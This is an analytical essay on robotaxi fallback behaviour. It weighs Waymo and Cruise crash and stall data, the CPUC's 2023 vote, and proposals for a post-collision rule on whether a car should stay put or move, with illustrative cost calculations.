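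The benefit is large if Waymo's estimates are roughly right. Understanding AI reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 involving a driverless Waymo in which someone was hurt or an airbag went off. The fleet probably drove more than 100 million miles in that time. At Waymo's estimated rates, human drivers would have had more than 400 such crashes over the same distance. Stalls would have to do a lot of harm to outweigh 350 avoided crashes. Many of those crashes would also have blocked a lane and needed an ambulance, so a fleet that sometimes stalls might still obstruct fire crews less than the drivers it replaces. Nobody has measured this, but the possibility is a good reason not to judge stalls in isolation.

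Human drivers also get in the way of emergency crews, and in California they can receive a $490 fine and a point on their license for failing to yield. The city's records don't include a comparable count of these incidents, so neither the companies nor the city can show whether robotaxis are better or worse. Nicholson and colleagues told the CPUC that the difference is how quickly a blockage clears, because eye contact and a gesture work much faster than a call to a remote adviser.

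A good crash record can also be falsely reassuring if it covers too few miles. On 7 August 2023, Cruise told the CPUC that its cars had 73% fewer collisions with a meaningful risk of injury than human drivers in a comparable setting. Its cars had driven just over three million miles by then, and eight weeks later one of them dragged a pedestrian.

Waymo's record is far longer, at 170 million miles by December 2025, but it still provides little data on deaths. In *Blame-Free Robotaxi Crashes Are Still Crashes*, Koopman divides each death equally among the vehicles in the crash, which gives Waymo 0.47 deaths over roughly 100 million miles. He calls this roughly comparable to 0.63 for human drivers, but 0.63 is the probability of at least one fatal crash in that distance, at a rate of one per 100 million miles. The expected number of fatal crashes is 1, so Waymo compares better than he suggests.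 He is right that two fatal crashes are too few to settle the comparison.

### The case against an average

Koopman accepts that fewer injuries are better, but he treats a lower average injury rate as the minimum requirement and asks what remains wrong once a company has met it.

Koopman imagines that all cars become autonomous overnight and annual road deaths in the United States fall from 40,000 to 10,000, but all 10,000 victims are children in school-zone crosswalks, killed by speeding robotaxis that ran red lights. He thinks the public would reject this outcome despite the 30,000 lives saved. He calls such patterns "risk hot spots". His examples include "imposing external societal risks as a result of a vehicle's own risk reduction actions", such as stopping in a lane and blocking an emergency vehicle.

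The thought experiment is less decisive than it looks, because much of it concerns what the public would accept rather than what is right, and because going back to human drivers would cause 30,000 more deaths a year. It is more convincing as an argument about what a company must do once it finds a recurring problem. An engineer who knows that the cars keep stopping in front of fire stations can fix that without causing more crashes. Koopman therefore wants separate minimum standards, so that a company can't offset blocked fire engines with a low injury rate.

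He also asks who bears the risk. Passengers choose a robotaxi and benefit from the ride, but people waiting for an ambulance, or sitting on one of the city buses that Waymo cars blocked during the blackout, made no such choice. One stall delayed a bus by 41 minutes, and if it had 40 people on board, they lost more than 27 hours in total. But people outside the cars also benefit. If Waymo's figure for pedestrians is right, its cars have made walking safer, which counts against the idea that they simply shift danger from passengers to everyone else.

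Stopping can also cause crashes. On a rainy day in October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo car that was not qualified for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge. It stopped in the right-hand lane about 30 meters past an entrance ramp, where there was no shoulder. Four vehicles got around it. After two minutes and 18 seconds, an SUV tried to do the same and collided with a pickup truck in the next lane. The truck broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain. Nothing touched the Waymo, but the company reported the crash to NHTSA.

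In at least 41 of the 78 crashes that Understanding AI reviewed, another vehicle hit a stopped Waymo. In 24 of these, the Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or a red light, where any driver would have stopped. Six happened while a Waymo was picking up or dropping off a passenger, and in at least one crash the car was in a no-stopping zone. Smith told Understanding AI that one could ask whether stopping there was legal, or whether a taxi would have done the same. The second question is more useful for judging a robotaxi, because taxi drivers often stop illegally but usually have some sense of where stopping is dangerous.

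Koopman argues that crashes like these should be counted even when the other driver was at fault. A robotaxi that brakes unexpectedly could be hit from behind twice as often as other cars without being to blame, and its passengers would still be hurt. One Waymo was rear-ended after stopping for a "potential nearby emergency vehicle" that may not have existed. Making robotaxis more responsive to sirens, as fire departments want, could cause more such crashes.

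Even when a crash is in the database, a count of crashes can leave out the harm a car causes by staying stopped. In Scottsdale, Arizona, in November 2025, a teenager got out of a Waymo that was traveling at 35 mph. The car braked hard but ran over his foot at 4 mph, then stayed on it for more than eight minutes until emergency crews lifted it off. This would count as one injury no matter how long the car stayed on his foot.

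### The CPUC's vote of 10 August 2023

The CPUC had to weigh these arguments before most of this data existed. It voted 3–1 to let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour.

CPUC's *Resolution TL-19145* (2023), which covers Cruise, addresses the narrow question of whether the company's passenger safety plan was complete and reasonable under rules from 2020. Those rules set no performance targets for the cars. The CPUC left the cars' technical safety to the DMV and set no limit on the size of the fleet. It agreed with the city that unplanned stops were hazardous and that minor incidents could give early warning of serious ones. But it called the city's reports "anecdotes" that were not robust enough to change the outcome.

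San Francisco had also calculated that Cruise's cars had a much higher rate of injury crashes than human drivers. The CPUC was right to reject this calculation, which used four crashes in about 790,000 miles and compared city driving with a national average. A safety driver was in the Cruise car in three of the four crashes, and another road user rear-ended the car in three of the four.

The CPUC accepted weaker evidence in Cruise's favor. It wrote that Cruise had a "good safety record" and that none of the reported incidents had caused bodily harm. But the resolution's appendix describes a crash in June 2022 in which a driverless Cruise car stopped partway through a left turn and a speeding Toyota Prius hit it. People from both cars received treatment for what Cruise called "allegedly minor injuries". The CPUC may have meant only the five collisions under Cruise's latest permit. Either way,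 if 790,000 miles were too few to show that the cars were dangerous, a similarly short record was weak evidence that they were safe.

Commissioner John Reynolds, formerly Cruise's top lawyer, voted for the robotaxi expansion and did not recuse himself, according to Mission Local (2023). Los Angeles Times' *Massive expansion of driverless robotaxis approved for San Francisco* (2023) reports that he dismissed the fire department's incidents as "anecdotal data analysis lacking sufficient rigor" and said that safety was the DMV's concern. He also said the CPUC couldn't change its earlier rules without a lengthy process. CPUC's press release that day (2023) quoted him conceding that there was not yet enough data to compare the cars with human drivers.

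Genevieve Shiroma, the only commissioner to vote no, drew the opposite conclusion from the same lack of data. She said the commission lacked "sufficient information" to evaluate safety. When colleagues called the evidence anecdotal, she asked how they would feel if a family member were trapped in a burning building. She did not oppose robotaxis in general, but wanted to postpone the vote until 1 November so that the companies could explain why their cars kept interfering with emergency crews.

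Shiroma had the better argument. The city had only anecdotes partly because the CPUC had never required the companies to report stalls, and because Cruise had withheld its retrieval figures from the public until three days before the vote. Reynolds had a point about the rules, but Shiroma was asking for a delay of less than three months, not a new standard.

By 1 November, a Cruise car had dragged a pedestrian and the company had lost its DMV permits. Delaying the vote might not have prevented that, because Cruise could already give free driverless rides anywhere in the city at any hour. As the company had stressed to the CPUC, the vote was about fares, not the number of cars. The CPUC adopted its stoppage reporting requirements in November 2024, more than a year after Cruise's driverless cars had left the streets, so they never applied to that service.

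## Writing a fallback rule that checks whether stopping or moving is safe

A robotaxi can drag a pedestrian while pulling over or block an ambulance by stopping, so its fallback needs a safety check as much as any other maneuver does. Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, argue that a car that acts without analyzing its surroundings isn't performing a minimal-risk maneuver. It may still end up in a minimal risk condition, but any other behavior could also lead to one.

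In earlier work, some of the same researchers simulated a remotely driven car that loses its connection on a city street and brakes in a straight line while another vehicle follows. They varied how hard the car braked and how quickly the driver behind reacted, and concluded that this fallback was unsafe under their assumptions.

### The parts of a rule

The draft rule below covers the moments after a collision, when a wrong choice has done the most harm. Its details are only examples.

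| Part | Draft rule after a collision |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Any contact, unless the software can rule out that it involved a person |
| Options | Stay put, move clear of an immediate danger such as fire, or pull over |
| Condition for moving | Someone at the scene or watching live video confirms that nobody is under or against the car |
| Override | Anyone at the scene can make the car hold still; emergency crews beside it can order it to move |
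| Time limit | After 15 seconds without a remote answer, the company calls 911 and sends a technician |
| If no option qualifies | Stay put with hazard lights on and keep requesting help |

The right trigger depends on what can go wrong. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, list nearly 30 reasons for a minimal-risk maneuver. Some are faults or sudden hazards during normal operation, some involve the limits of the operational design domain, and others are events the designers never considered. The reason determines what the car can still rely on. For example, a car that has lost its connection can still detect the curb, but one with a broken lidar may be unable to.

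A best-practice document from an industry consortium, AVSC (2023), uses the word "triggers" for conditions that exceed the system's design capabilities. When one occurs, the car can request remote help. Many of the robotaxis that got in the way of San Francisco's fire crews had apparently detected no problem, so a rule also needs triggers from outside the car, such as a firefighter's call.

Cruise's software based its response partly on which side of the car had made contact, and it misidentified the side. The draft rule avoids that failure because its trigger is deliberately broad and ignores the side.

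Designers need to rank the possible stopping places. Kröger and Brettin treat a highway lane as the worst place to stop and a hard shoulder as usually the best. They consider a city lane less dangerous than a highway lane because traffic is slower. The risk levels in their diagram are illustrative, not measured. They also warn that moving a car out of its lane after it has stopped can increase the danger, because the remote connection may drop partway, a fault may make the car swerve into a faster lane, or the move may confuse drivers who expect the car to stay where it is.

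A rule that ranks stopping places by crash risk alone would allow a curbside stop across a fire station's driveway. BSI's definition of a minimal risk condition is more useful here than J3016's because it refers to reducing the risk of "a collision or other loss", and a delayed ambulance could count as such a loss.

Some research software already checks each option before using it. In *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024), tested in a driving simulator, the car drops a planned lane change and follows its lane instead if the escape path for the lane change might overlap with space another vehicle could reach. As a last resort, the car makes an emergency stop without this check. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) describes a sequence of fallbacks that starts with a braking maneuver that designers have verified in advance for every state in which the robot should operate.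 If braking fails, the robot backs up to its last safe state, then searches for a new plan, then calls a human.

A fallback rule needs a last resort, and stopping without a check is a sensible one if the only concern is a collision. But a robotaxi can't assume that stopping is always acceptable, because the stopped car could block an ambulance, and no advance test can establish where ambulances will be when it stops.

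Legal rules differ on who may override the car. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarizes draft UN guidance, proposed by the United Kingdom, that lists instructions police and similar officials might give, including "stop after collision" and "move out of way". A manufacturer could comply through remote staff or by letting the official drive. In Germany and Switzerland, according to Kröger and Brettin, a remote operator must check the maneuvers the car proposes for rejoining traffic. In Switzerland, if the car can't leave by itself, only a driver at the scene may move it.

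European Union rules let a fully automated car leave its minimal risk condition only after the system's own checks "or/and" an operator confirm that the cause is gone. The "or" is a weakness after a collision, because the same software that misjudged the impact could also clear the car to drive. ISO 23793-1 is stricter and always requires human interaction before the car resumes driving.

Waiting also needs a limit. *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), a study based on expert interviews, gives the example of a car that stays behind another vehicle, which may carry little risk at first but can become more dangerous if the car hesitates for long. The car's response at the deadline matters more than the deadline's length. In *Safety-Oriented Dynamic Path Planning for Automated Vehicles* (2025), a planner that runs out of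 time uses the latest path that passed its safety check, a part of the previous plan that is still safe, or a safe path to a stop, so running out of time never leads to an unchecked movement. The 15-second limit in the draft works similarly, because it brings in more people without releasing the car.

Kröger and Brettin describe an operator who must either leave the car in a dangerous position or move it at an unacceptable risk of hurting someone. They suggest avoiding this dilemma by keeping the car off roads where its fallback would be unsafe, even if it can normally drive there. Brettin and colleagues propose a similar limit for remotely driven cars.

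That principle is sound for a highway tunnel without a shoulder, but applying it strictly would close much of San Francisco to robotaxis. A milder version would send fewer cars down streets where one stopped car blocks everyone. Kröger and Brettin wrote about privately owned cars and acknowledge that a fleet adds problems, such as too little shoulder space for several cars to stop at once.

### Moving at once or waiting after a collision

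Suppose a robotaxi has hit something and stopped in a city lane. It can pull over at once or wait two minutes while someone checks. Waiting delays other drivers, but moving could injure someone lying undetected under the car. Let *p* be the chance that someone is there, *H* the extra harm from driving on, and *C* the cost of waiting. Moving at once is better only if

*p* × *H* < *C*

With invented values of $50 a minute for the blocked lane and $10 million for the injury, a two-minute wait costs $100. Moving at once is better only if *p* is below 100 ÷ 10,000,000, or 1 in 100,000.

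The $50 is a high estimate of the cost of waiting, which favors moving. It assumes that 120 people lose an average of one minute each, valued at $25 an hour, but even in heavy traffic only about 60 cars would reach the spot in two minutes. The formula also assumes that the check always detects the person. If it detected nine in ten, waiting would prevent slightly less harm and the threshold would rise to 1 in 90,000.

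After a car hits an unidentified object that could be a person, the chance that someone is underneath is surely far above the threshold. Even at 1 in 1,000, the expected harm from moving is $10,000, a hundred times the cost of waiting. The chance might fall below the threshold after a contact that clearly involved no pedestrian, such as another car tapping the rear bumper at a red light.

A company would struggle to prove that a given type of collision rarely leaves a person under the car. If it reviewed *n* collisions of that type and never found anyone there, the true rate would be below 3 ÷ *n* with 95% confidence, by a common statistical rule of thumb. Showing a rate below 1 in 100,000 would therefore take 300,000 such collisions. Staged tests with dummies could provide some evidence, but only for the positions someone thought to test.

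The threshold changes a lot if the car is blocking an ambulance. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each minute of delay raises the patient's chance of dying by 1 in 1,000. If a death also counts as $10 million, each minute costs another $10,000.

| Invented case | Cost of waiting | Move at once only if the chance is below |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked lane, answer in 15 seconds | $12.50 | 1 in 800,000 |
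| Blocked lane, answer in 2 minutes | $100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Blocked lane, answer in 10 minutes | $500 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Blocked ambulance, answer in 15 seconds | about $2,500 | about 1 in 4,000 |
| Blocked ambulance, answer in 2 minutes | about $20,000 | about 1 in 500 |

Blocking an ambulance raises the acceptable chance about 200-fold, and a patient in worse condition would raise it further. But the fourth row suggests that finding out faster whether someone is under the car is better than driving off unchecked. A paramedic standing beside the car can look underneath in a few seconds. The ambulance may also have come for the person under the car, and moving out of its way could injure that person further.

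The formula leaves out who bears the harm. It treats 100,000 two-minute waits as equal to one severe injury. Many people would reject that trade even if every number were right, because a pedestrian may lose the use of her legs to save each driver two minutes, and she gains nothing from the cleared lane.

Some planning software distinguishes between the people at risk. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) compares planners that minimize the risk to their own car, to others, or to everyone together. Minimizing everyone's risk worked best at a simulated T-junction. Minimizing only the risk to others left the car itself at significant risk, often without protecting others much better. Such a planner can weigh one person's injury against another's, but its designers still have to decide whether to count delays.

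One defensible answer is for the car to wait whenever the formula favors waiting, but to move only when the formula favors moving and someone has confirmed that the way is clear. The car can skip that confirmation if staying put would itself endanger a life.

### Smith's minimum standard for a stop

A rule also needs a standard for judging where the car ends up. Smith's essay for Stanford CIS proposes replacing J3016's single term, "minimal risk condition", with two. The "attainable" minimal risk condition is the best state the car can reach given all current limitations, including those of its automated driving system. The "expected" minimal risk condition is the state the car should reach given the limits of the road and the rest of the vehicle, ignoring those of the automated driving system.

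The expected condition requires, at minimum, that the car stop outside any active travel lane unless a problem with the surroundings or the rest of the vehicle prevents it. In Smith's example of the car whose sensors are disabled by a deer, stopping in the lane is the attainable condition and stopping on the shoulder is the expected one. Stopping in the lane may be the best choice left, but it still counts as a failure of the automated driving system.

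Smith doesn't lower this standard for a badly designed system. A car without adequate backup power may have to stop in its lane when the main supply fails, but Smith would still expect it to reach the shoulder. The standard also separates Level 3, where a human has to meet it, from Level 4, where the system does. Smith doesn't think that failing to meet it always deserves blame or proves that the company chose the wrong level.

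The floor would have helped to judge Cruise's stalls in 2022, when cars stood in crosswalks after losing their connection to a server. It is less useful for judging the dragging, because the Cruise car had stopped in an active lane and a floor that favors leaving the lane would, if anything, have encouraged the pull-over. Smith's exception for the surroundings ought to cover a woman under the car, but the software had not detected her. A floor for where the car should stop therefore also needs a condition for when the car may move.

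Smith's earlier hierarchy of stopping places would add some detail. It runs from stopping in place, through narrow and wide shoulders, to a parking lot or the front of a hospital emergency department. The hierarchy has to depend on circumstances, because the front of an emergency department is an excellent place to stop with a sick passenger but a poor one for an empty car with a software fault.

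Smith argued in his essay on the December 2025 blackout that the traffic jams showed why J3016 needs a minimum standard. Whether his argument about Level 3 applied to Waymo depended on whether its cars simply pause in an active lane while they wait for help, and on whether a human driver would do the same.

Waymo (2026) has since answered the first question in a January filing to the CPUC. It explained that cars that ask for confirmation at a dark signal wait until remote staff respond, and that some stayed stopped at intersections that night. Human drivers also stop at dark signals, but they don't usually wait several minutes for permission to go, so Smith's argument seems to apply.

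Level 3 is still an awkward label for these cars because it requires a person who can take over the driving, and Waymo's remote staff only give advice. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Koopman suggests that the cars arguably drop to Level 2 for a few tens of seconds when they ask for help, then return to Level 4. At Level 2 a person is driving with assistance, and Koopman argues that supplying even one necessary input can make someone a driver. Smith's test is more useful for a fallback rule because it depends on whether the car is left in a bad place, while Koopman's could apply even if the car keeps moving.

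The new UN rules address the same problem with a requirement about unreasonable disruption to traffic. A British proposal summarized by GlobalAutoRegs clarifies that slowing for a traffic light or waiting at an unprotected turn doesn't violate this requirement. A robotaxi that blocks a junction for ten minutes is harder to defend under it than under J3016, which addresses only the risk of a crash.

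### The evidence in *When Stopping Fails*

*When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026), a survey by researchers at two University of California campuses, argues that fallbacks based on passive stopping are inadequate for city streets. The researchers collected publicly documented incidents from news reports, government filings and a state legislative hearing, sorted each one by the part of the driving software that seemed to have failed, and suggested an improvement.

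The survey's table has 11 entries from 2022 to 2026. Five involve perception (detecting and recognizing things around the car), six involve planning, and seven involve control (carrying out the plan), with many entries assigned to two categories. The survey concludes that stopping can reduce the immediate risk of a collision but doesn't keep the car out of other people's way. It recommends that cars be able to recognize police and other authorities, follow gestures and spoken instructions, and accept more help from remote staff.

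In one of its cases, several robotaxis pulled over as a precaution during severe weather in Austin and partly blocked traffic, including near a ramp. Police officers had to move some of them. The cars had carried out their fallback as intended but stopped in bad places, so a check on the stopping place might have prevented the obstruction without any other change to the cars.

The survey is weaker evidence of how often this happens or why. Five of its 11 entries come from a single hearing in April 2024, and two describe general patterns of stalling instead of particular incidents. One involves a food delivery robot. In four, the main complaint is that the car moved or drove on when it shouldn't have, so they fit poorly in a table of stopping incidents.

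Some of the details are also wrong or doubtful. The survey attributes the injury in the Cruise dragging to the car's "sudden stop", but Exponent found that the car drove on after stopping, which points to the opposite remedy. Another entry describes a robotaxi preventing a police response to a mass shooting. This is probably the June 2023 shooting, where police said the robotaxi delayed nobody.

For the North Beach jam, the survey recommends pulling over before stopping. But if Cruise's second explanation was right, most of the cars were stuck in a queue on a narrow street and may have had nowhere to pull over.

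Tandon and colleagues acknowledge that their sample is small and that inconsistent reporting makes the full picture hard to see. They intended the sample to be representative but don't describe how they chose it. They also had no access to the companies' software, so assigning a stall to "planning" or "control" is partly guesswork.

Their proposals are at different stages. A gesture-recognition system they cite identified almost 97% of traffic controllers' signals, in about 0.6 seconds. It misread about one signal in 33 even under controlled conditions with a fixed set of gestures, and it is unclear how well such a system would work in smoke or with the officer partly hidden.

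Their suggestion for handling this uncertainty is more useful for a fallback rule. The software would estimate how confident it is that it has read a gesture correctly and that the person making it has authority, and the planner would use both estimates. After a collision, a car could stay still in response to a doubtful gesture but require a clear one before moving, since waiting unnecessarily usually does less harm than moving because of a misread gesture.

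### Estimating the risk of a maneuver

A fallback rule with numerical limits needs software that can estimate risk before the car acts. One recent attempt, *CoSel* (2026), predicts how other road users will move, scores the risk of the driving software's chosen maneuver, and looks for a different maneuver if the score exceeds a "risk budget" of 0.3.

In its simulated test, the chosen maneuver exceeded the budget at 21% of the decision steps, and the cars still had 31 collisions. Lowering the budget could have changed at most four of them, because in the other 27 the software had already rejected a maneuver before the collision. In those four, the score never went above 0.24, and in three of them the car drove into a pedestrian.

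Choosing a cautious threshold may not be enough to make a fallback safe. Most of the collisions happened after the check had worked, presumably because it worked too late or because the alternative was also bad. The score was also exactly zero at 63% of the steps. Among those steps, it can't separate a risk of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 100,000, a distinction the collision calculation requires.

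*Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) addresses the more basic question of whether a stop will succeed. A walking robot can't safely freeze mid-stride, so its software estimates how difficult stopping would be at each moment. The researchers simulated 59 movements, including walking, dancing and fighting, and triggered ten stops near the riskiest point of each. Stops failed in 9 of 510 trials for movements with low difficulty scores and in 45 of 50 trials for those with the highest scores.

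Robotaxi designers could borrow from humanoid robots the idea of scoring how safe a stop would be before the car needs to make one. The score could include the width of the street, the distance to a fire station driveway and the number of other robotaxis nearby. A car with a minor fault could then stop before it enters a narrow block instead of halfway along it. The score would be less reliable for a robotaxi than for a humanoid, because a fire crew's behavior is much harder to simulate than a humanoid's balance.

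The fallback rule also depends on how harm is measured. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) covers cases in which an ordinary minimal-risk maneuver isn't enough and a more aggressive maneuver might reduce the damage. It estimates the severity of an impact from the relative speed between the car and what it hits. That is reasonable for a collision, but someone trapped under a moving car travels at nearly the same speed as the car, so a measure based on relative speed alone would rate a dragging as almost harmless.

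### Longer waits, shared sensors and overloaded staff

Adding conditions can make cars wait more, and waiting caused the stalls. The check in *CoSel* slowed trips even in the control scenarios, where the average time rose from 30.7 to 33.3 seconds, or about 8%. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* recommends reporting how often a robot falls back alongside its collision rate, since a robot that is safe only because it constantly stops isn't useful.

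Delay is a strong objection to routine human checks but a weak one to a check after a collision, because collisions are much rarer. Waymo's cars encountered dark traffic signals thousands of times during the blackout, so a confirmation step at dark signals can cause long waits across a city. If a fleet had ten collisions in a day and each car waited two minutes, the cars would block lanes for a total of 20 minutes, and most of those lanes would probably have been blocked anyway.

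A harder problem is that the check may rely on the same sensors that misjudged the collision. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that someone is under the car, and a scan misses 1 in 100 such people. After a clear scan, the chance is still about 1 in 10,000, ten times the threshold for a two-minute wait. A second clear scan with the same miss rate would lower it to about 1 in a million, but only if its errors were independent of the first scan's. If both scans used the same lidar, which couldn't see the space under the bumper, the second would add almost no information.

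A check after a collision should therefore use different kinds of evidence. The Cruise car's side camera showed the woman's legs, its wheels were turning abnormally, and bystanders could see her. A rule can also treat missing information as a reason to stay put, such as when the car tracked a pedestrian a second before the impact and can't find her afterward. Koopman's demand that the position of everyone nearby be unambiguous before the car moves has the same effect.

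Remote staff watching through the car's cameras would share some of its blind spots, though they can also listen, rewind the video and talk to people at the scene. Their capacity is also limited. In Waymo's account of the blackout, requests for remote help began to rise well above normal at about 5 p.m., and the company suspended its service about 55 minutes later. More than 96% of the 1,593 long stoppages ended with the cars driving on by themselves. Waymo cautions that some of the stoppages had other causes, such as congestion, and that it can't always determine whether remote help was necessary.

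Besides telling its cars about blackouts, Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. Both changes should shorten the queue, but a car that had just hit someone might still not get a quick answer if its request had to wait behind hundreds about traffic lights.

Such a request could go to the front of the queue. The 1,593 stoppages came to about 145 an hour, and collisions would be a small fraction of that even on a bad day. Smith has described poor systems for sorting and assigning requests as a weakness across the industry, and better sorting would take little effort here. The time limits could also differ. A car at a dark signal could proceed without a person's approval after a short wait if its sensors showed a clear junction, while a car that had hit something would stay until a person had checked.

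If the network failed completely, the car would get no remote answer and might block its lane until a technician or police officer arrived. At $50 a minute, an hour's wait would cost $3,000, raising the threshold for moving at once to about 1 in 3,300. A car that had just hit something it couldn't identify should probably still stay where it was.
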